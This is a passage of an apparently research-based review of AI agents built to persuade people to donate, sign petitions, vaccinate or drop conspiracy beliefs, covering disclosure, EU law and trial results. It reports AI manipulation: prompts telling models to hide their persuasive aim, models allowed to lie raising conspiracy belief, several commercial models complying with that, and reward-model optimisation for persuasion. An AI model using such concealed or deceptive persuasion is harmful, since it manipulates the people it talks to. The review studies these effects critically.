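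Tomaino's explanation is that people see little point in arguing with an AI. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than people, and many said that it could not really hold an opinion or that its position was fixed in advance. This complicates the case for disclosure as a safeguard. If telling people that an agent is an AI makes them less inclined to object, they may examine its reasons less carefully, and rational persuasion requires careful examination. An agent could try to offset this by asking for objections and answering them, but these studies did not test this. The studies also concerned opinions, and people may argue harder when an AI asks for their money.

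Disclosure may also affect the organisation behind the agent. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to judge a described political campaign contact. The study randomly varied whether a human or an AI chatbot would conduct the conversation and whether the aim was to inform or persuade. In both countries, people judged AI outreach less acceptable, less beneficial and more threatening to their freedom to form their own opinions. They also trusted the organisation less and were more inclined to avoid future contact. Stating an aim to persuade rather than inform had the same five effects.

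The participants in this experiment only imagined a conversation, so the results do not contradict Tomaino's. People can disapprove of AI persuasion in general and still be persuaded by it in a particular conversation. The setting was also political, and people may object less to persuasion for a children's charity. A charity should still measure trust as well as donations, because an agent could raise money today and make donors less willing to hear from the charity again.

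None of these results justifies hiding the agent's identity. People are entitled to know what they are talking to, even if knowing does not protect them. Fan and colleagues cite other studies in which AI labels did not reliably reduce a message's influence.

### Training people to resist AI persuasion

Because labels offer limited protection, Fan and colleagues tested LLMimic, a tutorial of about 15 minutes in which people play the part of a language model in training. Participants predict the next word, imitate good answers and choose between responses according to a reward. They also see how a model can learn to use emotional appeals and personalisation.

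The researchers randomly assigned participants to the tutorial or to a video on the history of AI, and then to one of the three agents described above. The final analysis included 274 people. The tutorial group had 42% lower odds of doing what the agent wanted than the video group. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so if half of the video group had complied, a 42% reduction would mean that about 37% of the tutorial group did. Plausible reductions in the odds ranged from 4% to 65%.

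Compliance fell with all three agents, including the one collecting for Save the Children. A charity might see that as a loss, although some of the lost donations may have come from people who would not have given after more thought. The tutorial group showed some signs of telling good requests from bad. Among participants who agreed to pay, those who had taken the tutorial offered more to the charity on average ($71.81 against $62.54) and less to the MakeMePay agent ($43.18 against $60.82). These averages leave out everyone who refused, and participants knew no real money would change hands.

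The hotel results are less encouraging, because people who had taken the tutorial rated the hotel agent as more truthful than the video group did, even though the agent used biased information more than any other tactic. Participants' scores for AI literacy and trust in AI also did not explain why the tutorial reduced compliance. The trial supports the idea that a short lesson can make people more resistant to AI persuasion, but it gives little evidence that the lesson makes them better at spotting manipulation.

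### What the law requires

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act covers manipulation, and Article 50 covers disclosure. Both applied by December 2026. Article 5 has applied since 2 February 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if those techniques appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

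A good cause does not by itself exempt a chatbot from the EU AI Act's ban on manipulation. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban applies even without an intention to manipulate. But the ban requires significant harm, so it leaves out much of what a careful designer would forbid. For example, a chatbot that falsely promises to match a 30-cent donation deceives the donor but probably does not cause significant harm. Other laws, such as consumer protection laws, may still apply.

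The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* say that developers may experiment with manipulative techniques before releasing a system. This exemption does not cover real-world testing, so a charity testing an agent on its donors should not rely on it. The guidelines also say that companies providing chatbots should build in safeguards against harmful manipulation, and that organisations using the chatbots should not bypass those safeguards.

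The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) confirm that Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of chatbots must ensure that people know they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious from the context. Designers should be wary of that exception, because many of Shi and colleagues' participants mistook a labelled bot for a human. The duty does not require providers to disclose that a chatbot aims to persuade.

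Providers must also mark AI-generated content, including text, in a machine-detectable form. A July 2026 amendment to the Act gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The rules also cover American organisations whose AI output reaches users in the EU.

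California's bot disclosure law, SB 1001, took effect on 1 July 2019. As enacted, it prohibited using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Asking for a charitable donation does neither, so the law probably would not have covered a donation agent that posed as a human.

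## What fundraising conversations between people show

PersuasionForGood records both what persuaders said and whether persuadees gave money, but it gives designers limited evidence about which of the strategies they allow will work. Researchers have found only a few strategies in it that correlate with donating or refusing, and even those may be results of the persuadee's decision rather than causes of it.

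### Ten strategies and 252 persuadees

Wang and colleagues made the first attempt to link strategies to donations, using the 300 conversations they had labelled. They kept only each person's first completed task, which left 252 persuadees. They used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a yes-or-no outcome change with each of several factors. Of the ten strategies, only donation information had a statistically significant association with giving, meaning that an association at least that strong would arise less than 5% of the time if the strategy made no difference. Personal story had a slightly larger estimated association, but it was the rarest label, so the estimate was probably less precise. The other eight estimates were close to zero.

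One significant result out of ten is weak evidence. If none of the strategies mattered, ten independent tests would produce at least one significant result about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Researchers who run many tests usually correct for this by demanding stronger evidence from each, but Wang and colleagues did not.

In *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026) reanalysed the same 300 conversations with a model that controlled for age and four psychological traits. Each additional use of donation information was associated with about 28% higher odds of donating. This makes it less likely that the association arose simply because persuaders gave more donation information to older or kinder people. But the reanalysis is not independent confirmation, and traits measured before the chat cannot show how willing a persuadee had become by the time the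 persuader gave the information.

Wang and colleagues offer two explanations for the link between donation information and donating. Clear instructions may make donating feel easier, or people who already intend to donate may ask how to do it. Donation information tended to come late in the conversations, which fits both explanations, since a persuader might explain the procedure just before asking for money or in reply to someone who has decided to give.

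### All 1,017 conversations

Petrova and colleagues used more conversations and finer labels, recording whether each of 41 strategies appeared at all in each conversation. However, the language models that applied the labels often disagreed. The researchers corrected for multiple tests with the Bonferroni method, which multiplies each p-value (the probability of seeing a difference at least that large by chance alone) by the number of tests.

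None of the 11 strategy categories was significantly associated with donating. Petrova and colleagues then put the nine categories that appeared in at least 20 conversations into one logistic regression. Its pseudo R-squared was 0.015, on a scale where 0 means the model fits no better than one that gives every persuadee the same 54% chance of donating, and 1 means it fits perfectly. For a randomly chosen donor and non-donor, a model using only the categories would give the donor the higher predicted chance of donating 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

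The persuadees' own words were more informative. Qwen, the main labelling model, also rated each persuadee's turns for sentiment and for interest in donating. Adding the average ratings raised the pseudo R-squared to 0.082, which still leaves most of the variation unexplained.

Petrova and colleagues also tested the 22 individual strategies that appeared in at least 20 conversations. Only guilt induction was significantly associated with lower donation rates. Of the persuadees who faced it, 32.7% donated, compared with 56.0% of the others. In a typical example, a persuader says that children are dying of hunger every minute and asks, "Don't you want to help stop that?" Reciprocity had the most robust positive association, with 72.2% donating when it appeared and 52.2% when it did not. Commitment and consistency, which includes reminding people of what they have already said or done, had a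 borderline positive association, with 63.5% donating when it appeared and 51.2% when it did not.

### Working through the guilt figures

Of the 104 persuadees who faced guilt induction, 34 donated and 70 did not, so their odds of donating were 34/70, or about 0.49. Of the other 913, 511 donated and 402 did not, giving odds of about 1.27. The odds ratio divides one by the other:

(34/70) / (511/402) ≈ 0.38

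An odds ratio of 1 would mean no association, and a ratio below 1 means that donating was less common with guilt. Persuadees who faced guilt were 58% as likely to donate as those who did not (32.7% versus 56.0%). The odds ratio is 0.38 rather than 0.58 because it compares odds, which are the probability of donating divided by the probability of not donating.

Petrova and colleagues also fitted a model that included guilt, reciprocity, and the persuadee's average sentiment and interest. The odds ratio for guilt moved from 0.38 to 0.60, with a plausible range from 0.37 to 0.95. For someone who would otherwise have a 56% chance of donating, an odds ratio of 0.38 lowers that chance to about 33%, and 0.60 lowers it to about 43%. Much of the gap therefore disappears among persuadees who sounded similarly positive and interested.

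### Did guilt put people off, or did refusals prompt guilt?

The adjustment is an attempt to deal with confounding, which occurs when some other factor affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. The obvious candidate here is reluctance to donate. Suppose that 80% of keen persuadees donate and 20% of reluctant ones do, and that guilt makes no difference to either group. Suppose also that persuaders use guilt mostly on reluctant people, so that 80% of the persuadees who face guilt are reluctant, compared with 40% of the others. Then 32% of the persuadees who faced guilt will donate (0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 80), compared with 56% of the others (0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 80). These invented figures almost exactly reproduce the real gap, even though guilt has no effect in the example.

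Reverse causation is a related problem, in which the supposed effect produces the supposed cause. For example, a persuader may resort to guilt because the persuadee has already said they won't give.

The timing of guilt suggests that this happened at least some of the time. Petrova and colleagues divided the 104 conversations by when guilt first appeared:

| First use of guilt | Conversations | Donated |
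|---|---|---|
| Early | 37 | 45.9% |
| Middle | 35 | 34.3% |
| Late | 32 | 15.6% |
| Never | 913 | 56.0% |

Conversations with late appeals to guilt did worst, as one would expect if persuaders turned to guilt after other appeals had failed. After correction, only this group differed significantly from the conversations without guilt. Conversations with early appeals to guilt also did worse than those without, but there were only 37 of them, so the uncertainty is about 16 percentage points either way and the true difference could be zero. Persuaders can also appeal to guilt early in response to an early sign of reluctance.

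After adjustment for sentiment and interest, the estimate of 0.60 could still understate or overstate the harm done by guilt appeals, and these data can't establish which error is larger. Qwen's ratings cover the whole conversation, including what the persuadee said after the guilt appeal. Persuadees' replies to guilt were much less positive than their replies to other strategies, and 27.2% were negative. If guilt made those replies less positive, the adjustment removes part of its real effect and understates the harm. The estimate could also overstate the harm if the ratings missed some of the reluctance that was there before the appeal.

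The guilt result holds up when a different model labels the conversations. The gap was 23.0 percentage points with Mistral's labels and 23.9 with Phi-4's, almost the same as the 23.3 with Qwen's. This is good evidence that the association is not an artefact of one model's labels. But all three models labelled the same conversations, so their agreement does not rule out confounding.

Petrova and colleagues suggest that guilt may backfire because of reactance, the tendency to resist when one's freedom to choose seems under threat. That explanation is plausible and consistent with the data, but the data are also consistent with persuaders having used guilt more on people who were going to refuse anyway.

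### Reciprocity has the same problem

Reverse causation can also make a strategy look more effective than it is. In Petrova and colleagues' example of reciprocity, the persuader says, "That's great! Every bit helps," and then promises to match the donation, so the persuadee has evidently already agreed to give. The association for reciprocity was also less stable than the one for guilt, at 20.1 percentage points with Qwen's labels, 10.4 with Phi-4's and 5.8 with Mistral's.

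The choice of labels also affects which sentences seem persuasive. Wang and colleagues treat a promise to match a donation as self-modelling, which had almost no association with giving in their analysis. Depending on which paper they read, a designer could take the same promise as an example of a successful strategy or an ineffective one.

*Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies* (Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2020) gives a simpler case. Service agents say "you're welcome" after clients thank them, so the phrase appears in conversations that went well, but saying it more often would not make more conversations go well. The researchers studied 4,861 volunteer counsellors on a text-message crisis line, where conversations with more positive counsellor language got better ratings. They measured each counsellor's habits in one half of their conversations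 and the results in the other half, and compared only counsellors who had worked the same shifts. Most of the apparent benefit of positive language disappeared, probably because some clients were both easier to help and easier to be cheerful with.

The same correction isn't possible for PersuasionForGood. Its 1,285 participants filled 2,034 roles, fewer than two each on average, so there is too little data on any one persuader to separate their habits from their reactions to persuadees. Random role assignment prevented persuaders from choosing easy persuadees, but they could still change strategy in response to the person they were paired with.

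### Why the donation amounts are unreliable

Petrova and colleagues also report that persuadees gave $0.67 on average when guilt appeared and $2.34 when it did not. These amounts are not a sound basis for design decisions, because the paper's overall average is $2.17, whereas Wang and colleagues reported $0.35 and capped each person's donation at their task payment.

Goodall and colleagues report an even stranger average of $39.74 for the 300 labelled conversations, with a median of $0.25. That average implies a total of almost $12,000, more than five times the total that Petrova and colleagues' average implies for all 1,017 conversations. A few impossibly large entries, perhaps typing errors or amounts in the wrong unit, could produce averages like these.

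Whether someone gave at all is a safer outcome than the amount given, because an impossibly large entry counts the same as a gift of $0.25. Petrova and colleagues' total of 545 donors also matches the original paper. But the yes-or-no outcome still needs checking. Goodall and colleagues count 220 donors in the 300 labelled conversations, but 88 persuadees in that set broke their promise to donate, which leaves at most 212 donors.

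### What presence or absence hides

The average conversation in PersuasionForGood contains 4.4 different strategies, and appeals to norms, morality or values appear in 72% of conversations. Comparing conversations with and without one strategy therefore means comparing different mixtures of strategies. The comparison also treats a persuader who mentions the charity's rating once the same as one who mentions it five times.

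Some strategies depend on order by definition. For example, a record that foot-in-the-door appeared does not show whether the larger request followed. Guilt after a refusal and guilt as an opening line are also recorded the same way, although the timing figures suggest they occur in very different conversations.

Shaikh, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the Ordering of Rhetorical Strategies in Persuasive Requests*, studied the order of rhetorical strategies in 49,855 loan requests from an online forum. Requests that gave concrete details, then described the loan's impact, then gave more details succeeded 34% of the time, while requests that gave details twice and then described the impact succeeded 27% of the time. Requests that ended with two polite sentences succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 48.5% for all requests.

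Polite endings are associated with successful loan requests but may not cause the success. Shaikh and colleagues took 974 weak requests, added the endings of successful ones, and had their trained model predict the results. The predicted success rate did not change, but deleting the weak passages raised it from 11% to 43%. Their explanation is that people who close politely also take care over the rest of the request. These results are a model's predictions rather than lenders' decisions. A loan request is also simpler than a conversation, since it is a single message with no replies to react to, but confounding is visible even there.

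PersuasionForGood is too small for a thorough study of the order in which persuaders use strategies. There are 1,000 possible sequences of three with ten strategies, about one for each conversation in the dataset, and almost 69,000 with 41 strategies.

### What a planner can learn from these conversations

A planner needs to know what would happen if it used one message rather than another at a particular point in a conversation. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, write this as the average of

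*Y*(*h*, *a*) − *Y*(*h*, *a*′)

where *Y* is the outcome, *h* is the conversation so far, and *a* and *a*′ are two possible next messages. The history *h* is the same on both sides. In recorded conversations it usually isn't, because people who heard message *a* had often said different things beforehand from people who heard *a*′. Comparing their donation rates mixes the effect of the message with the differences between the people.

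Matching conversations with the same history would help, but Fresh and Shin point out that almost every history is unique. Some messages also never appear after certain histories. Persuaders in PersuasionForGood hardly ever used urgency, so a designer can learn almost nothing from the collection about how urgency would work. Even if two histories did match, a message has more than one feature that could affect the result. The example of guilt above also contains a claim about child hunger, so a bad result could come from the claim, the accusing question or both.

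Opening messages avoid part of the problem, because a persuader who speaks first cannot be reacting to the persuadee. But persuaders who open differently may also differ in skill, and many openings are just greetings.

The conversations still give designers realistic wording, show which replies tend to follow which strategies, and suggest that a persuadee's expressed interest is worth tracking. A designer who already has ethical doubts about using guilt will also find little reason in them to think that dropping it would reduce donations. But the conversations do not provide a ranking of strategies. A planner that copied the associations would give donation instructions to people who had just refused, because providing that information tends to accompany success.

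Strategy may still matter despite the weak overall results. Noisy labels and crude coding can hide real effects, and a helpful strategy can look useless if persuaders save it for people who are hard to persuade. To find out what a strategy does, researchers have to assign it at random.

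## What randomised trials show about choosing a strategy

A persuader in PersuasionForGood may have turned to guilt because the persuadee was already refusing. Randomly assigning the strategy before the conversation begins prevents the persuadee's reluctance, or any unmeasured trait, from influencing the choice. In a large trial, a difference between the groups' average outcomes must then come from the strategy or from chance, and researchers can calculate how large a difference chance would plausibly produce.

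Random assignment supports causal conclusions only about what researchers randomise. In most of these trials, that is the instruction in the model's prompt, which stays the same for the whole conversation while the model adapts its sentences to each reply. Such a trial can show whether an instruction to use facts beats an instruction to tell stories, but not whether a story would have worked better than a fact in the fourth turn, after a particular objection, which is the kind of choice a planner has to make.

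People who leave a trial partway through can also make the randomised groups differ. In the vaccination trial by Sehgal and colleagues, 72 of the 648 parents assigned to a chatbot started the session but left before answering the main question, compared with 20 of the 649 assigned to leaflets or no message. If the parents who left were the least open to vaccination, the chatbots would look more effective than they were. The researchers estimated the missing answers statistically, but this works only if the parents' recorded characteristics account for who left.

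### Facts moved political opinions most

The largest trials of persuasion strategies for language models concern political opinions. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 19 language models argued for positions on 707 issues in conversations with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. They had to stay for at least two turns and could stay for up to ten, and the average conversation lasted seven turns and took nine minutes.

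The researchers randomly gave the model one of eight prompts. The most basic told it only to be as persuasive as it could. Others told it to present facts and evidence, tell stories, show that people like the listener agreed, appeal to the listener's own moral values (moral reframing), or draw out the listener's views at length before arguing (deep canvassing). One used techniques from debates in the British Parliament, and another described all these strategies and let the model choose.

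The information prompt moved opinions by 10.6 points compared with the control group, 27% more than the basic prompt's 8.3 points. The next-best prompt beat the basic one by only 1.4 points. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the basic prompt, which specified no strategy. One possible reason is that listening in the early turns leaves the model fewer turns for arguments.

GPT-4o also counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, and the prompts that produced more claims tended to persuade more. Each extra claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of opinion change. The correlation was 0.76, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship, but its plausible range runs from 0.05 to 0.99. The researchers randomised the prompts, not the number of claims, so the information prompt may have helped in some other way, such as by making the replies more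 relevant.

Extra training had larger effects than prompting in some models. Fine-tuning on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made no detectable difference, but using a reward model increased persuasion. The reward model was trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the listener's opinion. At each turn the persuader drafted at least 12 replies, and the program sent the one with the highest prediction. This method raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, from about 6 points to about 9. The largest gain from such training was 51%. Leading commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average.

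A reward model picks replies without identifying their strategies, so a designer would have to label the replies to learn which strategies it favoured. The information prompt and the reward model both tended to make the persuader's claims less accurate.

### Eight strategies for getting people to sign a petition

A charity needs people to act as well as agree. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues measured actions in their two petition experiments, which involved 14,779 adults in the United Kingdom. They used ten real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, pig welfare and child poverty. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition, and click a button. Anyone who gave up partway counted as not having signed.

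In the first experiment, in September 2025, a persuasive conversation raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points compared with a neutral conversation. It also raised the average amount participants donated to the organisation from their bonuses by 8 pence. Participants could do a tedious clicking task to raise more money, and the persuasive conversation slightly increased their clicks, but this result depended largely on the child poverty petition.

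The second experiment, in March 2026, assigned about 1,000 people to each of eight strategies and 2,000 to a control group. The last column of the table gives invented examples for a petition to protect trees.

| Strategy | What the prompt told the model to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional activation | Evoke empathy and moral outrage with vivid images | "Picture the oldest oak in your town lying in pieces." |
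| Implementation intentions | Help the person plan when, where and how to act | "When this chat ends, will you open the page and sign?" |
| Identity labelling | Describe the person as someone who acts on their values | "You sound like someone who stands up for nature." |
| Commitment escalation | Lead from shared values to an intention and then a pledge | "You say old woods matter. Would you back a law to protect them?" |
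| Anticipated regret | Ask how the person would feel after doing nothing | "How would you feel if they felled it and you hadn't signed?" |
| Information about the issue | Give new facts, evidence and expert findings | "Ancient woodland takes centuries to replace." |
| Information about impact | Show how individual actions produce results | "A petition like this one saved 40 trees last year." |
| Combined | Use any, all or none of the other seven | Any of the above |

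All eight strategies raised signing. The combined prompt raised it most, by 23.7 percentage points, followed by implementation intentions (21.2) and commitment escalation (20.6). Information about the issue raised it least (16.2), although it was among the best strategies for changing attitudes.

With about 1,000 people per strategy, chance could easily produce the 2.5-point gap between first and second place. The 7.5-point gap between first and last is harder to explain by chance, and a test across all eight strategies found that they differed (p = 0.002). The worst strategy still had about two-thirds of the effect of the best.

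The strategies may have had such similar effects because the conversations had so much in common. Every prompt began by telling the model to persuade the participant to sign, while the control group discussed a neutral topic such as recycling. Several minutes of attention to the cause and a direct request may have produced most of the effect, whatever the strategy. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that a persuader's main obstacle may be getting people to engage at all.

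Every prompt also instructed the model not to reveal that it was trying to persuade, so the trial does not show how well these strategies would work for an agent that states its aim, as a careful designer would want it to.

### Why changing minds and prompting action may differ

Hackenburg and colleagues also checked whether the conditions that changed attitudes most raised signing most. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. Neither correlation differs significantly from zero, so a strategy's effect on attitudes gave little indication of its effect on signing.

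These correlations are weak evidence that attitudes and actions are unrelated. A correlation of 0.18 across eight strategies is compatible with a true value from about −0.6 to 0.8, and a correlation of 0.05 across 15 conditions with one from about −0.5 to 0.5. The correlations also compare conditions rather than people. A person whose mind changed may well have been more likely to sign, even if the strategies that changed the most minds did not collect the most signatures.

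The results for information are more convincing. In both experiments, the conditions where participants said they had learned more had larger effects on attitudes (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85), but not on signing (−0.15 and −0.16). In the first experiment, the prompt to give facts about the issue had almost three times the effect on support for the petition that other prompts had, but about the same effect on signing.

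Hackenburg and colleagues explain this by distinguishing persuasion, which changes people's minds, from mobilisation, which gets people who already agree to act. In their data, attitudes changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who did. A person who already wants the trees protected may gain little from another fact but still need a reason to open the page now. In PersuasionForGood, 88 persuadees likewise agreed to donate but then gave nothing.

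This explanation is plausible, but the split between supporters and others came from an exploratory analysis. The researchers could not assign prior support at random, so supporters may differ in other ways, such as being more used to signing petitions. Signing also takes little effort, and these participants were paid for their time. The trial is therefore weak evidence about what would get someone to make a large donation, or to talk to the agent in the first place.

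### Facts also weaken conspiracy beliefs

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) challenged psychologists' long-held doubt that facts could change the minds of people who believe conspiracy theories. Psychologists had doubted this because such beliefs seemed to meet emotional or social needs. In the study, Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo summarised the theory in a sentence, and the participants rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Some then had three rounds of conversation in which the model argued against the theory, drawing on the evidence they had given, while a control group discussed an unrelated topic.

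The original paper reported that belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in one experiment and 12.3 points more in another. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that *Science*, which published the paper, later issued an expression of concern. The researchers had found that they had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that the public dataset contained stray rows. In September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data, which reduced the main sample from 2,190 people to 2,044. They still put the fall in belief at about 20%, and newer experiments have replicated the effect.

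Some of those experiments tested why the conversations work. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed one feature of the dialogue at a time and randomly assigned 1,290 believers to the versions. Six of the versions appear below.

| Version of the dialogue | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 points |
| The AI aims to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 points |
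| The AI gives much shorter replies | 13.8 points |
| Participants see the exchange as a debate | 11.9 points |
| Participants know that the AI will try to persuade them | 9.1 points |
| The AI uses no evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 points |

Only the version without facts did detectably worse than the standard one. Each comparison was likely to detect only large differences, of about six or seven points, so smaller effects may exist. The results are still encouraging for designers who want their agents to be honest, because an agent that announced its aim changed minds, as did one that tried only to inform.

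The shorter replies contained 18 factual claims per conversation instead of 26 and worked at least as well. This suggests that adding facts does not always make a conversation more persuasive. A few facts that answer the person's own reasons may be enough, and they leave the designer with fewer claims to check.

In a second experiment, with 903 people, belief fell by 14.6 points after a full dialogue, 11.8 after a single message tailored to the person's reasons and 1.4 after an unrelated conversation. The single message had an estimated 79% of the dialogue's effect (plausible range 58% to 101%). In the political experiments of 2025, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message, so the message had about two-thirds of the conversation's effect. If these estimates are right, the back-and-forth accounts for perhaps a fifth to a third of the total effect, and choosing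 a strategy turn by turn can account for only part of that.

The content also seems to matter more than who appears to deliver it. In a preregistered experiment with 955 people, *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found that conversations with an AI still reduced belief when participants thought it was a person. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 presidential election. One version of the AI tailored its arguments to the information behind a person's claim, and the other to the person's values. The two versions worked about equally well, but both checked the claim against the facts, so the experiment does not show that an appeal to values works alone.

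### When few facts are available

A fact-based agent has fewer facts to draw on just after a shocking event. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested such an agent within days of the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. They randomly assigned people with conspiratorial views of the event to a debunking dialogue, a list of the known facts or an unrelated conversation.

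The dialogue reduced belief by about seven points more than the unrelated conversation in both cases, and by about six points more than the list, a smaller effect than in studies of older theories. Investigators knew almost nothing about the motives of Trump's attacker, and in conversations about the attack the model used evidence and reasoning less than it does with older theories. It more often urged caution, asked what would change the person's mind or recommended reliable sources. In one reply, it pointed out that incomplete information is not evidence of a cover-up.

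The model chose these strategies itself, so the trial cannot show which of them worked. It does show that a dialogue can outperform a generic list of facts even when facts are scarce. The single message in *Just the Facts* did well without dialogue, but it addressed the person's own reasons, which a generic list does not.

### Models can promote conspiracy theories too

People can find a false claim convincing because it looks like evidence. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans, each of whom named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against the theory, and in most of the experiments they allowed it to lie.

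A version of GPT-4o without its safety training raised belief in the theory by 13.6 points when it argued for it and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The sizes of these effects did not differ significantly. Standard GPT-4o had similar effects in both directions. Participants rated the AI that promoted the theory as more informative and collaborative than the AI that argued against it, so high user ratings do not show that an agent is helping users.

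The effect on belief depended heavily on the model and prompt. An instruction to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in belief by about two-thirds without significantly weakening the debunking. GPT-5.2 mostly declined to promote the theories, and belief fell by 14 points even when the model was instructed to raise it. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually complied and raised belief by 16 to 23 points.

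In the last experiment, participants also wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it, though nobody posted anything. After debunking, the proportion who would share a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would share one opposing it rose by 22. Conversations that promoted a theory affected sharing much less, even with the models that raised belief most. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately believe. Measuring belief alone would again give the wrong idea of what people intend to do.

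### Vaccination chatbots and the leaflets they compete with

Health agencies already have leaflets, so a chatbot has to outperform them to justify its cost. In the trial by Sehgal and colleagues, government leaflets raised parents' intention to vaccinate by 0.53 standard deviations compared with no message. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary.) A chatbot with GPT-4o's usual style raised it by 0.48, and one limited to three conversational sentences per message raised it by 0.33. The plausible ranges for these effects overlap, so the ranking is uncertain, but the trial provides no evidence that a more conversational style helps.

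The leaflets were only about 600 words long, but parents had to spend at least three minutes on them, the same minimum as for the chatbots. Sehgal and colleagues describe an earlier American trial in which a GPT-4 chatbot did beat an official brochure. Parents in that trial spent much longer with the chatbot, which may explain part of its advantage.

Sehgal and colleagues also found that parents whose chatbots relied more on personal empathy had lower intentions to vaccinate afterwards. But the researchers had not assigned empathy at random, and a chatbot may well respond with more empathy to a parent who sounds worried.

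A trial in China had a very different outcome. Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, tested a chatbot with parents of unvaccinated girls aged about 12 to 15. They randomised 180 whole school classes and included 2,671 parents in the final analysis. After two weeks, 7.1% of parents in the chatbot group had booked or obtained the vaccine for their daughters, compared with 1.8% of those who received only the usual local promotion. In the chatbot group, 17 girls had received the vaccine and 75 had appointments.

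Parents' willingness to vaccinate fell slightly in both groups, and neither willingness nor confidence in the vaccine changed significantly more with the chatbot than without it. A researcher who measured only attitudes would have missed the main benefit. In Sehgal and colleagues' trial, by contrast, intentions rose but reported vaccinations did not.

The distinction between persuasion and mobilisation may explain some of this difference. More than 70% of the Chinese parents were willing to vaccinate before the trial began, while parents in Sehgal and colleagues' trial rated their likelihood of vaccinating at 27 out of 100 on average. The Chinese parents often asked about practical matters such as cost, availability and appointments, and an agent that answers these questions can help a willing parent act without changing the parent's mind. In the chatbot group, 49% consulted a health professional,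 compared with 18% of the control group.

The two trials also differed in country, health system and length, so comparing them is not conclusive. Hou and colleagues did not include a leaflet, and a good one with the same practical details might have produced much of the gain.

*A behaviourally informed chatbot increases vaccination rates in Argentina more than a one-way reminder* reports a field trial that compared a chatbot with a simpler one-way reminder and with no message. The chatbot more than tripled uptake of the next dose of a COVID-19 vaccine compared with no message, and also beat the reminder. The rise over no message was 1.56 percentage points, or about 16 extra vaccinations for every 1,000 people. A charity or health agency should ask for both the relative and the absolute increase, because tripling a very low rate can still leave most people unvaccinated.

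Some vaccine chatbots may do harm. *Effectiveness of chatbots on COVID vaccine confidence and acceptance* describes trials in three Asian countries and territories with 2,045 guardians of children and older people. Among guardians of children in Hong Kong, 26% of chatbot users became less accepting of vaccination, compared with 12% of non-users. Among guardians of children in Singapore, 29% of chatbot users lost confidence in the vaccine's safety, compared with 10% of non-users. In Thailand, fewer chatbot users than non-users lost confidence in the vaccine's effectiveness. Because the trials covered several groups and outcomes, some of these differences could be due to chance, but they are a good reason to count the people who become more reluctant as well as measure the average change.

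### Choosing for a belief, an action or a habit

If the goal is to correct a belief, the agent should ask what convinced the person and answer those reasons with accurate evidence. The designer should also test a single tailored message and a well-written leaflet. Either may achieve most of the effect of a conversation, and people can check the whole leaflet before it is handed out.

If the goal is a single action, the agent should find out whether the person already agrees. Someone who doesn't may need evidence first, while someone who does is more likely to need a clear request, answers to practical questions and a plan for acting, preferably with the form or booking page already open. In the petition trial, helping people make a plan came within 2.5 points of the combined prompt, so a designer could leave out moral outrage and anticipated regret and probably lose few signatures. The designer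 should judge the agent by signatures, donations or appointments, because people's stated intentions can change when their actions don't.

None of these trials tested whether an agent can help someone build a lasting habit. Signing a petition takes a few minutes, whereas someone trying to exercise every week has to decide again each time, long after the conversation has ended. Implementation intentions are a reasonable place to start, because a plan such as "after I drop the children at school on Tuesday, I will walk for half an hour" applies again the following week. But the petition trial tested such plans only on an act people could complete straight away. To test them on a habit, researchers would have to count people's walks over several months and compare the agent with a simple weekly reminder.

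## Choosing a strategy by prompting and by look-ahead search

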